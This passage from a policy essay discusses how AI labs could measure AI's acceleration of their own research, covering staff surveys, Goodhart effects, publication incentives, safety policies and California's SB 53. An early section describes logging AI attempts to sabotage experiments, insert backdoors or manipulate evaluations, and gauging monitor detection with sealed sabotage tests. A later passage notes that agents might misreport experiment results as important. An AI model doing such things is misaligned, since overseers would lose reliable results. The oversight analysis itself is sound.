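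Labs would keep a separate record of incidents in which AI tried to subvert the research process, for example by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a backdoor or manipulating evaluation results. For each incident, staff would note the task, the model's level of autonomy, how they caught the attempt, and whether it looked deliberate or like a misunderstood instruction. An agent that manipulates an evaluation may increase the amount of code and number of experiments the lab counts while making the results worthless.

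The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on detection. Suppose models attempt sabotage ten times every quarter, and better monitoring raises the number of attempts caught from three to six. Recorded incidents double, though the models haven't changed. The lab could estimate its detection rate by instructing a model to attempt sabotage in a sealed copy of its systems. If monitors catch 60% of those attempts, six recorded incidents suggest about ten actual attempts. That estimate is too low if models are better at hiding attempts that nobody asked them to make. The lab should also divide incidents by agent-hours, because tripling the use of agents will probably produce more incidents even if the agents behave as before.

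Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety research with capabilities research. AI may speed up safety research less, because the results of safety research are harder to measure. A lab could look for this difference by reporting staff survey results separately for each team, since a companywide average would hide it.

### Better surveys

METR advises companies to ask about the value of people's work rather than its speed. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value employees now create, since they are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth the money and may be less biased. METR would shorten its own survey, because many participants reported fatigue, and survey the same people again later. Respondents expected their gain in value to reach 2.5 times by March 2027, and a second survey could be used to check that forecast against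 what they report then.

How a lab words and handles a survey can matter as much as how many people it surveys. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

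Anthropic named the safety level at stake in the survey's title, and told staff in the introduction that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. Five people initially answered higher than "unlikely". Anthropic asked those five what they meant, and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, but had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five. Still, when a company questions only the answers that imply high risk, any corrections will tend to lower the result. METR recommends wording the survey neutrally, letting people give any percentage, and describing how long each person had used the model.

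In advice published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt says companies should define uplift precisely, publish the survey question, and report how long people spent answering it. If a poll was low-effort, the company should say so. It should also give its institutional view and the views of key people, such as Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. Ideally, an outside organization would conduct the interviews and use the same method at every company.

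He would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting than from an unbiased sample. These employees would be less likely to confuse faster tasks with faster research, but they may be unusually excited about AI. A lab could survey both groups and publish the results separately.

Anthropic's staff poll, which produced the fourfold estimate, shows why the definition matters. In June, Anthropic said staff had estimated their output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". If staff understood the question that way, they left out projects that exist only because of AI, and the fourfold figure is less inflated than METR guessed. But they could still have counted extra charts and dashboards within their usual projects.

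### A measurement program inside a lab

A lab with a few hundred researchers could combine these ideas into a regular program, starting by writing down what each measure counts, which staff it includes and which AI model judges the results. If a definition has to change, the lab should calculate the measure under both definitions for at least a quarter, to avoid a break like the one in GitHub's commit counts. The main burden is keeping an old judge model running. The main weakness is that fixed categories go out of date. A list of research tasks from 2024, for example, might have no category for time spent reading agents' logs.

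To measure value, the lab could take a random sample of merged changes each month and have two senior people from other teams grade them three months later. The graders wouldn't know when each change was made or whether AI wrote it. For each change, they would estimate how many hours of work done without AI they would have given up to get it. A dashboard that nobody opened would score close to zero, however long it would have taken to build by hand. Mixing in a few changes from earlier years would show whether the graders' standards had drifted. If each grader spent 15 minutes per change, grading 200 changes would take 100 hours of senior staff time a month.

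A purely random sample would miss most of the best work. If the lab merges 20,000 changes a month and 20 of them provide half the total value, a sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of missing all 20. The lab should therefore grade every change that enters a core training run and sample the rest. Three months may still be too early to judge some research.

Time records would be less intrusive if the lab collected them for two weeks each quarter instead of continuously. They would cost little beyond the software, though the lab would lose some goodwill among staff. People may also work differently during those two weeks.

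Scheduling software can already supply the chip-hours for each experiment. Before each run, researchers would write down the question they want to answer, and afterwards they would note whether the result changed what they did. This takes a minute or two per experiment. The notes are the least reliable part of the record, because researchers will be tempted to let agents write them, and an agent might report that every result was important.

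These records would show what changed, but not how much of the change AI caused. Trials comparing people with and without AI would help, but METR expects them to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. Randomizing who gets each new model first would avoid that problem, because everyone would still have some AI help.

Suppose a lab has 200 researchers, half of them keep the old model for a month, and the new model makes people 1.3 times as productive. The lab loses as much work as 30 researchers would do in a month with the old model, or about 12% of what it could have produced. If researchers' output typically varies by a factor of 1.8 after adjusting for their past output, the 95% confidence interval for the speedup would run from about 1.1 to 1.5. Holding back only 20 people would reduce output by about 2%, but the interval would widen to between 1.0 and 1.7,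 which is too wide to be much use.

The lab could repeat the comparison for each new model and multiply the results. Three gains of 1.3 times would make a total gain of about 2.2 times, but the errors would compound too, so with 100 people in each group the interval would run from about 1.7 to 2.9. The total would also leave out any gain from the oldest model in the series.

METR suggests that a lab could get at least a little evidence about working without AI by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random. People would have a reason to answer carefully because they might lose their tools. METR would ask employers the question too. Each person selected would work more slowly for a month, and the small number of people would make any estimate of their lost output imprecise.

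### Rewarding the numbers

Under Goodhart's law, any of these measures can become unreliable if people have a reason to push it up or down. If an engineer's bonus depended on lines of code, she would have no reason to trim an agent's 550-line feature to 300 lines. Anthropic avoids this incentive by not rewarding staff for lines of code.

Token use would be even easier to inflate. Suppose a researcher usually spends $600 a day on agents, and the company starts rewarding heavy users. She could give every task to five agents and throw away four of the answers, which would raise her spending to $3,000 a day without changing her research. High token use was a reasonable sign that someone had handed a lot of work to agents before the reward, but it might now only reflect a desire for the bonus.

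The incentive can also push a figure down. A company whose safety policy imposes demanding requirements once the pace of progress doubles has a reason to prefer an estimate of 1.9 to one of 2. Staff who know what their answers will trigger may also lean toward lower estimates, which is one reason to keep the safety level out of a survey's title.

A lab can limit the damage by keeping these measures out of performance reviews and having people outside the research teams calculate them. Comparing measures that are hard to inflate together also helps. If token use rises fivefold and the graded value of merged work stays flat, the token figure is misleading. If pay depended on graded value, researchers would probably learn to inflate that too, by writing more impressive descriptions of their changes.

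### Why a company might publish a high figure, a low one or none

High automation figures help a lab sell coding agents, attract investors and recruit staff. Low figures may help it avoid regulation, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Evidence that AI works better without people could also increase public worry about unemployment.

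A company may also have non-commercial motives for publishing. Kahn reports that OpenAI published its acceleration figures at the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. High figures advertise OpenAI's agents, but they also support Pachocki's argument that the matter is urgent. Readers can't easily correct for such motives. A company would be more convincing if it committed in advance to a list of measures and a publication schedule, and kept to both even when the results were dull or embarrassing.

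Labs have good reasons to keep some figures secret. A detailed breakdown of compute would show competitors how much a lab has and which research it considers most promising. A list of AI permissions or a full account of a subversion incident could show attackers where the lab's controls are weak. Evidence about how AI speeds up research might help competitors go faster, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's autumn assessment for this reason.

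Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They consider four measures promising for this: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute, and capital's share of spending. Totals offer limited protection when so few companies report. If only two labs report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

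Someone also has to check the figures. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares the present situation to a law that makes companies such as Walmart publish their accounts but provides no auditors. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a partial substitute for audits. For the February report, Anthropic gave METR unpublished material but kept the right to veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. METR hopes to limit such control to redactions in future.

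### Company promises

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July promises an "eyes on everything" system that would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and other problems. The logs are meant for security, but they could also supply much of the data for the program above. The company also promises regular risk reports, with outside review once its models are highly capable.

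The policy's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to settle on a definition. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In the July version's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year, equal to two normal years of progress. A period of faster progress counts towards the baseline only if it lasted at least three model generations.

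A model reaches the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, if its help, measured against how researchers worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" threshold includes progress at five times the normal pace, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post about the second version of the framework, argues that the "Critical" threshold would trigger far too late, because seven months at that pace would bring almost three years of ordinary progress. The post adds that OpenAI doesn't define how to measure the pace, and that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators.

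The post would instead require a halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. An outside judge would be an improvement, but METR has considered its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, so it would also be hard to tell when this threshold had been reached.

### What the law covers

Rules that apply only to released models would miss some of the systems that matter most to research. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders also have less evidence about unreleased models. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used that model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field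 of research.

California's SB 53 covers internal use. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework, update it at least once a year, and address the risk that models used inside the company will get around its oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the provision quoted in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, provides a way to submit these summaries confidentially and requires reports of critical safety incidents to state whether internal use was involved.

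These provisions concern catastrophic risk, so they don't require a lab to report researcher uplift, agent hours or the pace of its research. A lab might include such figures in a risk assessment, but the summary is confidential.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) goes further. It proposes that Congress require companies to report publicly how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details. They would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. The federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

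In September, OpenAI repeated that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" this progress, and promised to keep publishing its own figures in the meantime. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed two California bills, then awaiting the governor's decision, that would set standards for AI auditors and independent safety assessors. OpenAI was also developing a system for reporting serious misalignment incidents, including those during internal use.

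The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the steps in OpenAI's federal blueprint must happen in order and depend on unstated prerequisites, although the blueprint reads like a list of obligations. OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards self-improvement, and asks CAISI to develop them urgently. Until CAISI or someone else develops these measures, each lab can choose its own definitions, and outside assessors will have no common standard for checking the results.
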